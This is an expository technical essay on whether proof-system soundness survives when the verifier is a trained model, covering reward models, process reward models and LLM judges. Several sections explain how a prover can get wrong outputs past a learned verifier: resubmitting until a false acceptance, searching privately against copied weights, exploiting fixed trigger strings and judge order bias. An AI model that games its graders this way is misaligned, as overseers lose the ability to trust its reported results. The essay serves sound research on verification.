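# Soundness when the verifier is a learned model

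## Proof systems and learned verifiers: the background

A proof system is a procedure for one party, the prover, to convince another, the verifier, that a claim is true. It is sound if no prover can get a false claim accepted, except with some small probability. Soundness lets a weak machine use the work of a strong, untrusted one. For example, a laptop can check a supercomputer's output without repeating the computation. The classical theory assumes that the verifier is a fully specified algorithm that runs as written. Machine-learning developers now often use a trained model as the verifier, to grade mathematical solutions, essays or answers to open questions for which nobody has written an exact test of correctness. Trained models make mistakes, and a prover may be able to find those mistakes and exploit them repeatedly. The classical theorems therefore do not apply directly to such verifiers,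 and it takes some work to determine which parts still hold.

### Interactive proofs

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) defined the interactive proof in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*. Two machines, a prover and a verifier, share an input $x$ and take turns sending messages. The prover has unlimited computing power. The verifier can toss coins and runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of $x$. At the end, the verifier accepts or rejects the claim that $x$ belongs to $L$, where $L$ is the set of strings that encode all true statements of a given kind.

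The definition imposes two conditions. Completeness requires an honest prover that, for every true claim, leads the verifier to accept with high probability. Soundness requires that for every false claim, and for every prover whatever its strategy, the verifier accepts with at most a small probability. If $\langle P,V\rangle(x)=1$ stands for the event that the verifier $V$ accepts $x$ after exchanging messages with the prover $P$, the conditions are:

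$$\text{Completeness:}\quad \exists P\;\;\forall x\in L:\;\; \Pr[\langle P,V\rangle(x)=1]\;\ge\; 1-\delta_c$$

$$\text{Soundness:}\quad \forall x\notin L\;\;\forall P^{*}:\;\; \Pr[\langle P^{*},V\rangle(x)=1]\;\le\; \delta_s$$

The numbers $\delta_c$ and $\delta_s$ are the completeness error and the soundness error. Goldwasser and colleagues required both to shrink faster than any fixed power of $1/n$ as the input length $n$ grows. The definition in Thaler's textbook *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (2023) requires only that both be at most 1/3, because repeating the protocol can make them arbitrarily small.

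The probabilities are over the verifier's coin tosses alone, not over claims or provers. The bound therefore holds for every false claim and every prover, so the property is also called worst-case soundness. Whoever runs the verifier needs to know nothing about the prover's program; as Goldwasser and colleagues observe, it is enough to trust the verifier's own coins. A bound against all deterministic provers also covers randomised ones, because if a randomised prover succeeds with probability $p$, some fixed setting of its random bits does at least as well.

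The verifier's coins are essential because without them, as Thaler explains, the prover could predict every message the verifier will send and write out the whole exchange in advance as a static proof. With both coins and interaction, a polynomial-time verifier can check the answer to any problem that some algorithm solves in a polynomial amount of memory. Most researchers believe this class of problems, called PSPACE, is much larger than NP, the class of problems with short static proofs.

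A verifier's rejection means that the prover did not establish the claim, but the claim may still be true. Completeness covers only true claims that the prover argues properly, and a prover may argue a true claim badly. The definition also doesn't require anyone to refute a false claim.

### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

A small example has most of these features. Suppose a prover hands over an $n\times n$ matrix $C$ and claims that it is the product of two known matrices $A$ and $B$. The obvious check is to multiply $A$ by $B$ again, but the fastest known methods need roughly $n^{2.37}$ steps and are impractical. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much cheaper test:

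1. Toss a fair coin for each of $n$ positions and write the results as a vector $r$ of zeros and ones.
2. Compute $Br$, then $A(Br)$, and separately $Cr$. Each is a matrix times a vector and takes about $n^2$ steps.
3. Accept if $A(Br)=Cr$, and reject otherwise.

A correct product always passes, so the completeness error is zero. For a wrong one, Alexandrova and Lei (2013), in *CSE525*, a set of lecture notes, prove that the chance of passing is at most 1/2. Let $D=AB-C$. If the product is wrong, $D$ has some nonzero entry $d_{ij}$. For $C$ to pass, every entry of $Dr$ must be zero, including the $i$-th, and that requires

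$$r_j \;=\; -\frac{1}{d_{ij}}\sum_{k\neq j} d_{ik}\,r_k .$$

If we toss the coin for $r_j$ last, the other coins have already determined the right-hand side. Since $r_j$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, it equals that fixed number with probability at most 1/2.

The bound is tight. Take

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad AB=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix},$$

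and let the prover claim 51 in place of 50. With $r=(1,0)$ both sides come to $(19,43)$ and the wrong matrix passes. With $r=(0,1)$ the two sides are $(22,50)$ and $(22,51)$, and the verifier rejects. Of the four possible vectors, the two that end in 0 miss the error and the two that end in 1 catch it.

A soundness error of 1/2 is not much use by itself, but the verifier can reduce it by repeating the test with new coins. If it accepts only when all $k$ runs pass, it accepts a wrong product with probability at most $2^{-k}$. Twenty runs reduce this bound to $2^{-20}$, or 1 in 1,048,576, for twenty times the work. For matrices with 10,000 rows, that is about six billion multiplications, compared with a trillion for the schoolbook product. Repetition also works for interactive proofs in general. When the honest prover always succeeds, requiring every run to pass reduces the soundness error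 from $\delta$ to $\delta^k$. If the honest prover sometimes fails, the verifier takes a majority vote instead, and both the soundness error and the probability of rejecting an honest prover shrink exponentially in the number of runs.

This argument requires the runs to use independent coins, because a second run with the same $r$ would give the same verdict. It also requires the prover to commit to $C$ before the verifier draws $r$. A prover that knew $r$ would be $(1,0)$ could put anything in the second column of $C$ without being caught.

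### Unbounded and bounded provers

The guarantee of Freivalds' check holds however much computing power the prover has, because the verifier makes its random choices only after the prover has answered. A guarantee that holds against provers with unlimited computing power is called statistical soundness.

Computational soundness is weaker because the bound has to hold only against provers that run in polynomial time. Brassard, Chaum and Crépeau introduced protocols with this property in 1986, and cryptographers call them arguments to distinguish them from proofs. Convincing "proofs" of false statements may exist in an argument system, but no prover can find one in a feasible amount of time, assuming that some mathematical problem is hard.

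Hash functions are a common source of such assumptions. A hash function compresses a long record into a short string. A prover can commit to the record by sending this string first, then revealing individual entries when the verifier asks for them. Because the string is shorter than the record, two different records must have the same hash. A prover that found such a pair could wait for the question and then answer from whichever record suited it. The protocol is safe if the hash function is collision-resistant, meaning that no polynomial-time algorithm finds such a pair except with negligible probability.

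Protocol designers accept the weaker guarantee because it allows more efficient protocols. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) builds protocols of both types for checking long computations that consult an outside source such as a human expert. The statistically sound protocol needs a number of message rounds that grows with the depth of the computation, while the computationally sound one needs a constant number. But the computationally sound protocol's bound on a cheating prover's chance of success depends on the prover's running time, whereas the statistical bound holds for any running time. Still weaker forms of soundness restrict the provers or the claims further.

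### What a learned verifier is

Classical interactive proofs need a claim with an exact mathematical meaning, such as $C=AB$. Chen and colleagues give this as the main reason such proofs do not transfer directly to AI systems, since whether each clause of a contract is acceptable depends on human judgement, for which nobody has a program. Even where an exact answer exists, a hand-written check can be too rigid. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) gives the example of a rule that marks "120 minutes" wrong because the reference answer is "2 hours".

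A learned verifier is a trained model that fills this gap. It takes a problem $x$ and an output $z$ and returns a score $v(x,z)$, often between 0 and 1. To get a verdict, the user picks a threshold and accepts every output that scores above it. The verdict may differ from the ground truth, the correctness the designer cares about. Methods for building learned verifiers differ mainly in their training labels.

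**Outcome verifiers** judge a whole solution by its final answer. The developer samples many solutions to problems with known answers, labels each solution right or wrong by comparing its answer with the known one, and trains the model to predict the label. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident wrong predictions. These labels are easy to produce, but a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning is still labelled "right".

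**Pairwise reward models** learn from comparisons. Each training example consists of a problem, a better output $z^+$ and a worse output $z^-$. The model gives each a score $s$, and training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(s(x,z^{+})-s(x,z^{-})\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

a loss based on the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people supply the comparisons by saying which of two responses they prefer. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, instead paired correct with incorrect solutions to the same school mathematics problem. Only the difference between two scores enters the loss. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one particular problem would leave the loss unchanged, so training on such pairs teaches the model to rank answers to the same problem and does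 not by itself fix a threshold that means the same thing across problems.

**Process reward models** (PRMs) score each step of a chain of reasoning. In the simplest version, human annotators mark every step as right or wrong, the model learns to predict the marks, and the user combines the step scores into one, for example by taking the lowest. This annotation is slow and expensive, so many developers generate the labels automatically. V and colleagues describe a method in which a language model continues the solution from a given step a fixed number of times, and the step counts as correct if any continuation reaches the right final answer. This measures whether the model can still reach the answer from that step, which is related to whether the step is valid but not the same. A wrong step can be labeled correct if the model fixes the error in a later step.

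**Language-model judges** produce their verdict as text. A developer can prompt a general-purpose model to grade an answer without training it further. V and colleagues report that prompted judges often do worse on reasoning benchmarks than models trained for the job. Some developers train a judge by fine-tuning a language model on written critiques, usually generated by another model, and take the score from the probability that the judge assigns to words that mean "correct". Others use reinforcement learning, or preference data built from correct and incorrect reasoning traces.

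Developers use the scores for three purposes. The first is to select among outputs, either by keeping the highest-scoring of many candidate solutions or by using step scores to decide which partial solutions a search should extend. The second is to supply a reward in training. Kirchner and colleagues, for instance, trained their prover by reinforcement learning on a reward that combined a solution's correctness with the verifier's score. Where no correctness labels exist, the score may be the whole reward. The third is to decide whether to rely on a particular answer. In *Self-Proving Models*, a lecture on models that learn to prove their own answers to a verifier, Paradise (2026) contrasts this with ordinary testing. A test may show that a model is right on 99% of typical inputs, but a user with a single output still does not know whether it is one of the wrong ones.

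### False acceptance, false rejection and the ROC curve

A learned verifier can accept a wrong output, which is a false acceptance (or false positive), or reject a right one, which is a false rejection (or false negative). The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of right outputs that it rejects. The made-up counts below are for a verifier that has scored 1,000 outputs, 600 right and 400 wrong.

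| Threshold | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | True acceptance rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 588 | 12 | 160 | 240 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 540 | 60 | 80 | 320 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 360 | 240 | 12 | 388 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

Raising the threshold removes false acceptances but adds false rejections. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the true acceptance rate against the false acceptance rate at every threshold. Here, as the threshold rises, the curve passes through (0.40, 0.98), (0.20, 0.90) and (0.03, 0.60) and ends at (0, 0), where the verifier rejects everything. A verifier that ignored the output and accepted at random would trace the diagonal. A perfect verifier's curve would reach the top left corner, where it accepts every right output and no wrong ones.

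The chance that an accepted output is wrong depends on both error rates and on the share of the prover's outputs that are wrong. At the threshold of 0.5, the verifier accepts 620 outputs, of which 80, or 13%, are wrong. If the problems get harder, so that only 60 outputs in 1,000 are right, and both error rates stay the same, the verifier accepts 54 right outputs and 188 wrong ones, so 78% of the outputs it accepts are wrong.

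The false acceptance rate is a learned verifier's closest equivalent to the soundness error $\delta_s$, but it averages over outputs rather than over the verifier's random choices. Freivalds' check rejects every wrong matrix with probability at least 1/2 on each run. The rate of 0.20 in the table, by contrast, is an average over 400 particular outputs. If the model computes its score without randomness, it accepts the same 80 wrong outputs each time, so running it twenty times catches none of them.

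## Which parts of the guarantee fail when the verifier is learned

The soundness of a classical proof system rests on four premises:

1. The verifier carries out exactly the check that its designer specified.
2. The verifier errs only through its own fresh coin tosses, so repetition removes the errors.
3. The bound on false acceptance holds for every prover.
4. The property that the verifier checks is the one its designer cares about.

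Freivalds' check satisfies all four when a correct program runs it on the right matrices. A learned verifier can fail any of them, and fixing one failure may not fix the others.

### Carrying out the specified check

Classical theory models the verifier as an algorithm that executes every check exactly, as Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) note in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. Even conventional software sometimes fails to do this. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) attacks tools that try to prove that a neural network behaves correctly on every input in some region. Its networks contain backdoors that activate only at a particular numerical precision, or when the computer adds numbers in a particular order. The tools do not model the hardware and software on which the network will run, so they can certify a network that misbehaves in use.

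A programmer can at least compare such a tool with its written specification, but a learned verifier has no such specification. The computer runs the weights faithfully, but nobody has shown that the function they compute is the check the developer wanted. For example, a judge that compares two answers should pick the same winner whichever answer comes first. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that swapping the order changed 32% of the verdicts of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, and 12% to 15% of the verdicts of stronger MiniMax models.

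How closely a model approximates the intended check also depends on the subject. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc et al., 2026) tested a method in which one language model questions another about its answer and then accepts or rejects it. The verdicts separated good answers from bad ones well in chemistry and physics on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions, accepted answers were hardly more accurate than rejected ones. The researchers attribute this to the verifier's lack of knowledge, and they claim no formal soundness for the method.

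### Fresh coins and repetition

Let $a(x,z)$ be the probability that the verifier accepts output $z$ on problem $x$, taken over the verifier's randomness. In a classical system, $a(x,z)\le\delta$ for every wrong $z$, so a wrong output passes all $k$ independent runs with probability at most $\delta^k$.

*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) requires the exact verifiers in its benchmark to have a soundness error of at most $2^{-23}$, about one in 8.4 million. In one task, the prover must show that two graphs are not relabelled copies of each other. The verifier secretly picks one of the graphs, shuffles its labels and asks which one it was. If the graphs are copies, the shuffled graph carries no information about the choice, so the prover can only guess and passes each round with probability 1/2, regardless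 of what it saw in earlier rounds.

A language-model judge that samples its verdict also tosses coins, but most of its errors may come from elsewhere. The weights may give some wrong proof an acceptance probability of 0.99, and every fresh run uses the same weights. If the user requires all $k$ runs to pass, the false acceptance rate becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[a^k\big]\;\ge\;\big(\mathbb{E}[a]\big)^k ,$$

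where the average is over wrong outputs. For $k>1$, the two sides are equal only if every wrong output has the same chance of passing. If every wrong output passes with probability 0.2, twenty runs reduce the rate to about $10^{-14}$, but a deterministic verifier with the same single-run rate stays at 20%. A majority vote can even do harm: a wrong output that passes a single run 60% of the time wins a majority of 101 runs about 98% of the time.

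In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) measured persistent errors of this kind. They trained language models to judge whether a Python program meets its description, ran each test item ten times, and recorded the share of items on which the verifier was wrong every time. Using different judges instead of repeated runs helps less than it would if the judges were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided only about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones.

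Repetition works again if the coins decide what the verifier inspects and the inspection is reliable. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a conference organiser picks one of a schedule's $J$ requirements at random and checks it against fixed records. A schedule with a conflict fails this check with probability at least $1/J$, regardless of any argument generated by the model that wrote it.

### Four forms of soundness

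The third premise, that the bound holds for every prover, has several weaker substitutes. To define them, let $D$ be a distribution over problems, and let $c(x,z)=1$ if output $z$ is right for problem $x$ and 0 otherwise. "Right" may mean that the final answer is correct or that every step is valid; the definitions work for either. Let the verifier $V$ be deterministic, with $V(x,z)=1$ for acceptance. Its false acceptances on problem $x$ form the set

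$$F_x=\{\,z:\;V(x,z)=1 \text{ and } c(x,z)=0\,\}.$$

A prover $P$ takes a problem $x$ and returns an output $P(x)$, perhaps after random choices or trial queries to the verifier. The four forms of soundness, from strongest to weakest, are:

$$\text{Worst-case:}\quad \forall x\;\forall P:\;\Pr[P(x)\in F_x]\le\delta,\quad \delta<1$$

$$\text{Per-problem:}\quad \Pr_{x\sim D}[F_x\neq\emptyset]\le\varepsilon$$

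$$\text{Against a limited class } \mathcal{P}:\quad \forall P\in\mathcal{P}:\;\Pr_{x\sim D}[P(x)\in F_x]\le\varepsilon$$

$$\text{On average:}\quad \Pr_{x\sim D}[P_0(x)\in F_x]\le\varepsilon\;\text{ for one fixed prover } P_0\in\mathcal{P}$$

In these bounds, $\varepsilon$ is the share of all outputs that are wrong and accepted, whereas the false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that are accepted. If 400 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and the verifier accepts 80 of those 400, $\varepsilon=0.08$ and the false acceptance rate is 0.20.

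For a deterministic verifier, each form implies the next:

- **Worst-case implies per-problem.** Suppose some $F_x$ contained an output $z$. A prover that always answers $x$ with $z$ would then succeed with probability 1, which exceeds $\delta$. So every $F_x$ is empty, and per-problem soundness holds with $\varepsilon=0$ for any $D$.
- **Per-problem implies limited-class.** $P(x)$ can lie in $F_x$ only if $F_x$ is not empty. So every prover, inside or outside the class, succeeds with probability at most $\Pr[F_x\neq\emptyset]\le\varepsilon$.
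- **Limited-class implies average.** $P_0$ belongs to $\mathcal{P}$, so the bound for the whole class covers it.

If the verifier is randomised, worst-case soundness implies per-problem soundness only when the per-problem definition allows each wrong output a small chance of acceptance. For example, twenty runs of Freivalds' check satisfy worst-case soundness with $\delta=2^{-20}$, yet every problem has wrong products that pass for some coin tosses.

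None of the implications runs the other way, as three verifiers show.

A verifier can have per-problem soundness without worst-case soundness. Suppose the problems ask for the product of two five-digit numbers drawn at random, and the verifier multiplies exactly, except that it accepts any product when the first number is 77,777. There are 90,000 five-digit numbers, so per-problem soundness holds with $\varepsilon=1/90{,}000$. But anyone who can choose the problem can make the first number 77,777 and get any product accepted.

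**Limited-class soundness does not imply per-problem soundness.** Suppose every output consists of an answer and a 128-bit argument for it, and the verifier judges correctly except that it accepts any answer followed by one fixed string $w$. For each answer it misjudges at most one argument in $2^{128}$, a share that vanishes as the arguments get longer. Let $\mathcal{P}$ contain the provers that draw up to $q$ arguments at random and submit one that passes. Each gets a wrong answer accepted with probability at most $q/2^{128}$, which is about $3\times10^{-27}$ for a trillion draws. But for every problem, the verifier accepts a wrong answer followed by $w$, so per-problem soundness fails for every $\varepsilon<1$.

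A prover that knows $w$ succeeds every time with almost no computation, so a limit on running time would not exclude it. A useful class of provers has to limit what they know about the verifier or how they search.

A verifier can have average soundness without limited-class soundness. Suppose that on each problem it accepts one in 10,000 of the wrong outputs that $P_0$ produces. If the class also contains a prover that draws from $P_0$ again after each rejection, the bound of one in 10,000 no longer holds.

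### Repeated attempts

Suppose that a prover cannot solve a problem, so that all its attempts are wrong, and that each independent attempt passes with probability $p$. The chance that at least one of $N$ attempts passes is

$$1-(1-p)^N .$$

If a learned verifier wrongly accepts each attempt with independent probability $p=1/10{,}000$, the chance that it accepts at least one is 9.5% over 1,000 attempts and 63% over 10,000. A machine prover can easily make that many attempts without knowing the verifier's weaknesses.

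The formula assumes that every problem has the same error rate. An average error rate of one in 10,000 could also come from a verifier that accepts everything on one problem in 10,000 and makes no false acceptances on the others. The table compares the two cases on a randomly drawn problem.

| Attempts | Chance of a false acceptance, errors spread evenly | Chance of a false acceptance, errors concentrated on 1 problem in 10,000 |
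|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.01% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% | 0.01% |

A test that draws one output per problem gives both verifiers the same score. Only the verifier with concentrated errors has per-problem soundness with $\varepsilon=1/10{,}000$, so retries do not help against it. In intermediate cases, the chance lies between the two columns because $1-(1-p)^N$ is a concave function of $p$.

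Even the middle column may be too optimistic, since a prover need not draw its attempts independently. In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) consider a model that is told which step the verifier rejected. An obvious strategy is to replace that step and try again until the verifier accepts. Revising in response to the verifier's feedback shifts the arguments away from the distribution on which the developer measured the error rate of one in 10,000, so that rate need not hold for them.

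### How published definitions fit

Published definitions do not always fit one of these four labels neatly, but two from Balcan and colleagues nearly fit. Their "simple" verifiers must have a small error on reasoning drawn from a fixed distribution, which is soundness on average. Their "trustable" verifiers must reject all faulty reasoning on most problems, which is per-problem soundness. Both definitions also require some completeness and allow a small chance that an unlucky training sample produces a bad verifier.

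Kirchner and colleagues formally define a sound verifier as one that gives a score of zero to every wrong solution that any prover from the same model family can produce. In their theorem, the family is all deterministic functions from problems to solutions. Every possible solution is the output of some function in that set, so the definition amounts to worst-case soundness. For their experiments, they relax it to a low false acceptance rate under a limited set of attacks that stay fairly close to honest solutions, which is soundness against a limited class. The limit on search matters more here than the limit to one model family, because some setting of a large language model's weights will make it print almost any given short string, including one like $w$.

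Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, define soundness over every possible solution to every problem, which is again the worst case. But they train by minimising an average loss over sampled problems and the outputs of the models being trained. Their theorem linking this training to soundness applies to an exact equilibrium of the training game, which they only approximate in practice.

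Hammond and Adam-Day separate the two aims. In their programming example, a low expected loss means that the verifier is probably right about a new program, even if a prover could fool it with some other program. A low worst-case loss means that no program is likely to fool it. They prove that minimising the average loss on a sample comes close to the best possible worst-case loss if two conditions hold. First, the worst loss in the sample must be close to the worst loss anywhere. Second, the strategy with the best average on the sample must also do nearly as well as possible on the sample's hardest case. A verifier that accepts anything followed by $w$ violates the first condition, because no sample of realistic size is likely to contain $w$.

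Zhang and colleagues examine whether earlier guarantees bound false acceptance for every prover strategy or bound an average error over a distribution of tasks. They would allow a learned checker in their own protocol only with a bound that holds for every strategy. In two stress tests, they instructed a language model to defend wrong answers, and a second model, acting as verifier, rejected most of the defences. These results cover only the provers tested, and another prover might get more wrong answers accepted.

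### Comparison with computational soundness

A learned verifier with computational soundness would be good enough for most purposes, since nobody could feasibly find its false acceptances. In the version that Micali (2000) defines in *Computationally Sound Proofs*, the prover and the verifier can both consult a random function, and the user chooses a security parameter $k$. For every false statement, every sufficiently large $k$ and every cheating prover that consults the function at most $2^{ak}$ times,

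$$\Pr[\text{the verifier accepts}]\;\le\;2^{-bk},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. The honest prover's and the verifier's work grows only polynomially with $k$. The user can therefore choose a $k$ that puts cheating beyond any physical computer while honest use stays affordable. When designers replace the random function with a real hash function, they need a hardness assumption about that function.

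When the verifier is learned, no hardness assumption supports soundness against a limited class of provers. The only evidence is how much searching attackers have done for false acceptances, and what they found. If they find one after 10,000 attempts, cheating takes at most 10,000 attempts, and a better method might need ten. If they find none, they have learned only that one method failed in the number of attempts they made. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that their learned proof systems lack the strength that the underlying theory has in cryptography.

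A learned verifier also has no known equivalent of $k$. A prover that keeps submitting wrong products to twenty runs of Freivalds' check, with new coins for each submission, needs at least about a million submissions on average to succeed. Doubling the number of runs to forty squares that figure, to about a trillion. Rerunning a deterministic learned verifier that accepts one wrong output in 10,000 leaves the expected number of submissions at 10,000.

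A learned verifier also reverses the order of events. Micali's definition fixes the cheating prover before drawing the random function, so no prover can have a successful forgery built in. With a learned verifier, the developer fixes the weights first, and the prover can then train against them for as long as its resources allow.

Classical proof systems also limit provers. *Interactive Oracle Proofs* lists several limits that restrict the structure of the prover's strategy rather than its computing power. In a probabilistically checkable proof, for instance, the verifier reads a few randomly chosen bits of a long proof, and the prover must not adapt one answer to earlier questions. Micali notes that a prover free to answer bit by bit can cheat with certainty. His construction enforces the restriction by making the prover commit to the whole proof through a hash before seeing the questions.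 The operator of a learned verifier can limit submissions, but a prover with its own copy of the weights can still search in private.

### Specification error

So far $c(x,z)$ has stood for the correctness that the designer cares about. A learned verifier never sees it directly. It learns from labels $\ell(x,z)$, and the labels may be wrong. Every accepted wrong output was either labelled wrong or labelled right (or would have been, had someone labelled it), so

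$$\Pr[V=1,\;c=0]\;\le\;\Pr[V=1,\;\ell=0]\;+\;\Pr[\ell=1,\;c=0].$$

The term with $V$ and $\ell$ is verification error, which occurs when the verifier accepts something that fails the standard it was trained on. The term with $\ell$ and $c$ is specification error. More training data or a better learning algorithm can reduce verification error, but neither affects specification error.

Suppose a developer wants to accept only valid solutions but labels a solution right whenever its final answer is right, as Kirchner and colleagues do for school mathematics. Of 1,000 solutions, 600 reach the right answer, and 30 of those contain an invalid step. A verifier that reproduces the labels perfectly accepts all 600. Its false acceptance rate is zero when measured against the labels, but it accepts 30 of the 430 invalid solutions (those 30 plus the 400 with wrong answers), or 7%. Even worst-case soundness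 relative to the labels would not reduce that rate. Rewarding a prover for acceptance also does not discourage such solutions, and the prover may learn to produce more of them.

Balcan and colleagues' definitions have the same limit. Their guarantees are relative to a target verifier that labels the data, so a learner reproduces that verifier's mistakes. They also note that their framework does not explicitly check whether an argument reaches its conclusion, so a series of valid steps that stops halfway can pass if the target verifier accepts it. Zhang and colleagues point out that Chen and colleagues, whose protocols consult a human expert, define correctness by the expert's judgements. This avoids the problem because an expert's mistake does not count as an error of the protocol, but the mistake still matters to whoever relies on the result.

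Exact verifiers can also have specification errors. If someone mistypes an entry of $A$, Freivalds' check will certify the product of the wrong matrices. But anyone can read the two matrices and find the mistake. A learned verifier's specification is implicit in thousands of labels, and checking the verifier against more labels from the same source will not reveal a systematic fault in those labels.

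### Whether worst-case soundness is too much to ask

Kirchner and colleagues argue that we can't expect models or people to be perfectly sound in informal domains. This is a reasonable objection to worst-case soundness as a general standard. Examiners and courts accept some bad arguments, but their verdicts are still useful. Where correctness is a matter of degree, as with the quality of an essay, the set $F_x$ has no sharp boundary, so requiring it to be empty has no exact meaning.

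Perfect soundness can also require a verifier to reject many correct outputs. In the extreme case, a verifier that rejects everything is perfectly sound. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, study a learner that judges reasoning steps one at a time and finds out after each verdict whether it was right. If the learner starts with a finite set $H$ of candidate verifiers, one of which is correct, it can limit its mistakes to about $\log_2|H|$. If it must never accept a wrong step, it may have to make $|H|-1$ mistakes, all of them needless rejections. With a million candidates, that is 999,999 mistakes compared with about 20. They also show that allowing one more false acceptance can remove an arbitrarily large number of false rejections. They therefore propose a budget for false acceptances, which the user can set according to the stakes.

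The objection does not show that soundness on average is enough, because that depends on what the prover can do. If a fixed model submits one answer to each problem and nobody optimises it against the verifier, the relevant measure is an average over that model's outputs. If a search procedure submits thousands of candidates, the bound has to hold for provers with that search budget. If an opponent can choose the problem, they can exploit the rare bad problems even when the verifier has per-problem soundness.

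A learned verifier is only partly comparable to a human judge. A human examiner sees a few attempts from each candidate and may become suspicious of a strange argument that keeps coming back. A deterministic model with fixed weights and no memory gives the same verdict on an argument however many times it is submitted, and a prover can test arguments on an identical copy beforehand.

Some claims in informal work can also be checked exactly, such as whether a quotation appears in the cited document or whether two sessions in a schedule overlap. A developer can check those claims with an ordinary program, which keeps the worst-case bound for them, and use the learned verifier for the rest.

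## What it takes to learn a sound verifier from data

A developer can use learning theory to work out how many labelled examples are enough to train a verifier with a given form of soundness, under certain assumptions about the verifier and the labels. Balcan and colleagues did this in 2025 for verifiers that check reasoning one step at a time. Soundness on average needs relatively few examples. Rejecting every faulty argument can need more than anyone could collect, although there are useful exceptions.

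The learner starts with a class $H$ of candidate step checkers. A step checker takes a problem and the first few steps of a solution, and outputs yes or no to classify whether the last of those steps follows from the problem and the earlier steps. To check a whole solution, or trace, the user runs the checker on the first step, then on the first two steps, and so on. The checker accepts the trace if every output is yes. Otherwise, it flags the step with the first no as the first faulty step. One candidate, the target $h^*$, classifies every step correctly, but the learner is not given its identity.

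For example, suppose every step applies one of 1,000 rules, some valid and some invalid, and $H$ contains one checker for each possible set of allowed rules. Then $|H|=2^{1000}$, and the target is the checker that allows exactly the valid rules.

### Simple verification

The easiest goal is soundness on average, together with completeness on average. Let $D$ be a distribution over problems paired with traces. The learner receives $m$ traces drawn independently from $D$, each with a label that gives the first faulty step or states that there is none. A checker errs on a trace if it accepts a faulty one, rejects a correct one or puts the first fault in the wrong place. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sample, the learner must output a checker that errs on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of new traces from $D$. It can do this by choosing any candidate that agrees with all the labels,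 provided that

$$m\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big(\ln|H|+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\Big).$$

The proof bounds the chance that a bad candidate, meaning one whose error on $D$ is more than $\varepsilon$, agrees with all $m$ labels. For any one bad candidate, this chance is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m\le e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most $|H|$ bad candidates, so the chance that at least one of them agrees with all the labels is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$, which is no more than $\delta$ once $m$ reaches the stated size. The target always agrees with the labels, so the learner always has a candidate to choose.

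With the 1,000 rules and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.01$, the bound is $100\times(693.1+4.6)$, or about 70,000 labelled traces. Doubling the number of candidates adds only 69 more traces. For infinite classes, Balcan and colleagues prove a similar bound that replaces $\ln|H|$ with the VC dimension of $H$ multiplied by the logarithm of the longest trace's length. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that $H$ can label in every possible way.

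This guarantee does not cover a prover that revises its trace after each rejection, and collecting more traces from $D$ does not help. Suppose that rule 817 is invalid but never appears in traces from $D$. Two candidate verifiers that differ only on rule 817 then have the same error on $D$, and no sample from $D$ can distinguish them, so the learner may well output the one that allows the rule. Each time that verifier rejects a step, the prover can try a different rule, until it reaches rule 817 and the verifier accepts.

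### Problems with few correct solutions

Balcan and colleagues define a stronger goal called trustable verification. It requires per-problem soundness, meaning that for all but a share $\varepsilon$ of problems, the checker accepts no faulty trace. Here, $D$ is a distribution over problems only.

How hard it is to learn a sound verifier depends on how many correct solutions a problem has. Suppose first that each problem has at most $k$, and that a trusted source, the "gold-standard reasoner", supplies all of them for each training problem. The learner can then generate its own faulty examples. It arranges the correct solutions in a tree, with the problem at the root and one step on each branch. At every point in the tree, it labels as faulty every possible next step that does not continue a correct solution. With one correct solution of 20 steps and 1,000 possible steps at each point, this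 gives 20 correct examples and 19,980 faulty ones.

These examples are enough because every faulty trace must leave the tree somewhere, and the step at which it first does so is on the list. A checker that gets every listed example right therefore rejects all faulty traces for that problem, including ones that nobody has ever written. Each candidate is now either entirely right about a problem or not, so the earlier proof works with problems in place of traces. The learner needs

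$$m\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big(\ln|H|+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\Big)$$

problems with their complete sets of solutions. For $|H|=2^{1000}$ and the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, that is again about 70,000.

This guarantee is much stronger and needs almost the same amount of data, but its conditions are hard to meet. A solution counts as correct only if it is on the gold-standard list, so the checker rejects valid solutions that the trusted source left out. The learner must also be able to enumerate the possible steps. If a step is any string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about $10^{94}$ of them. The bound on the number of problems still holds, but no computer could go through the faulty examples one by one.

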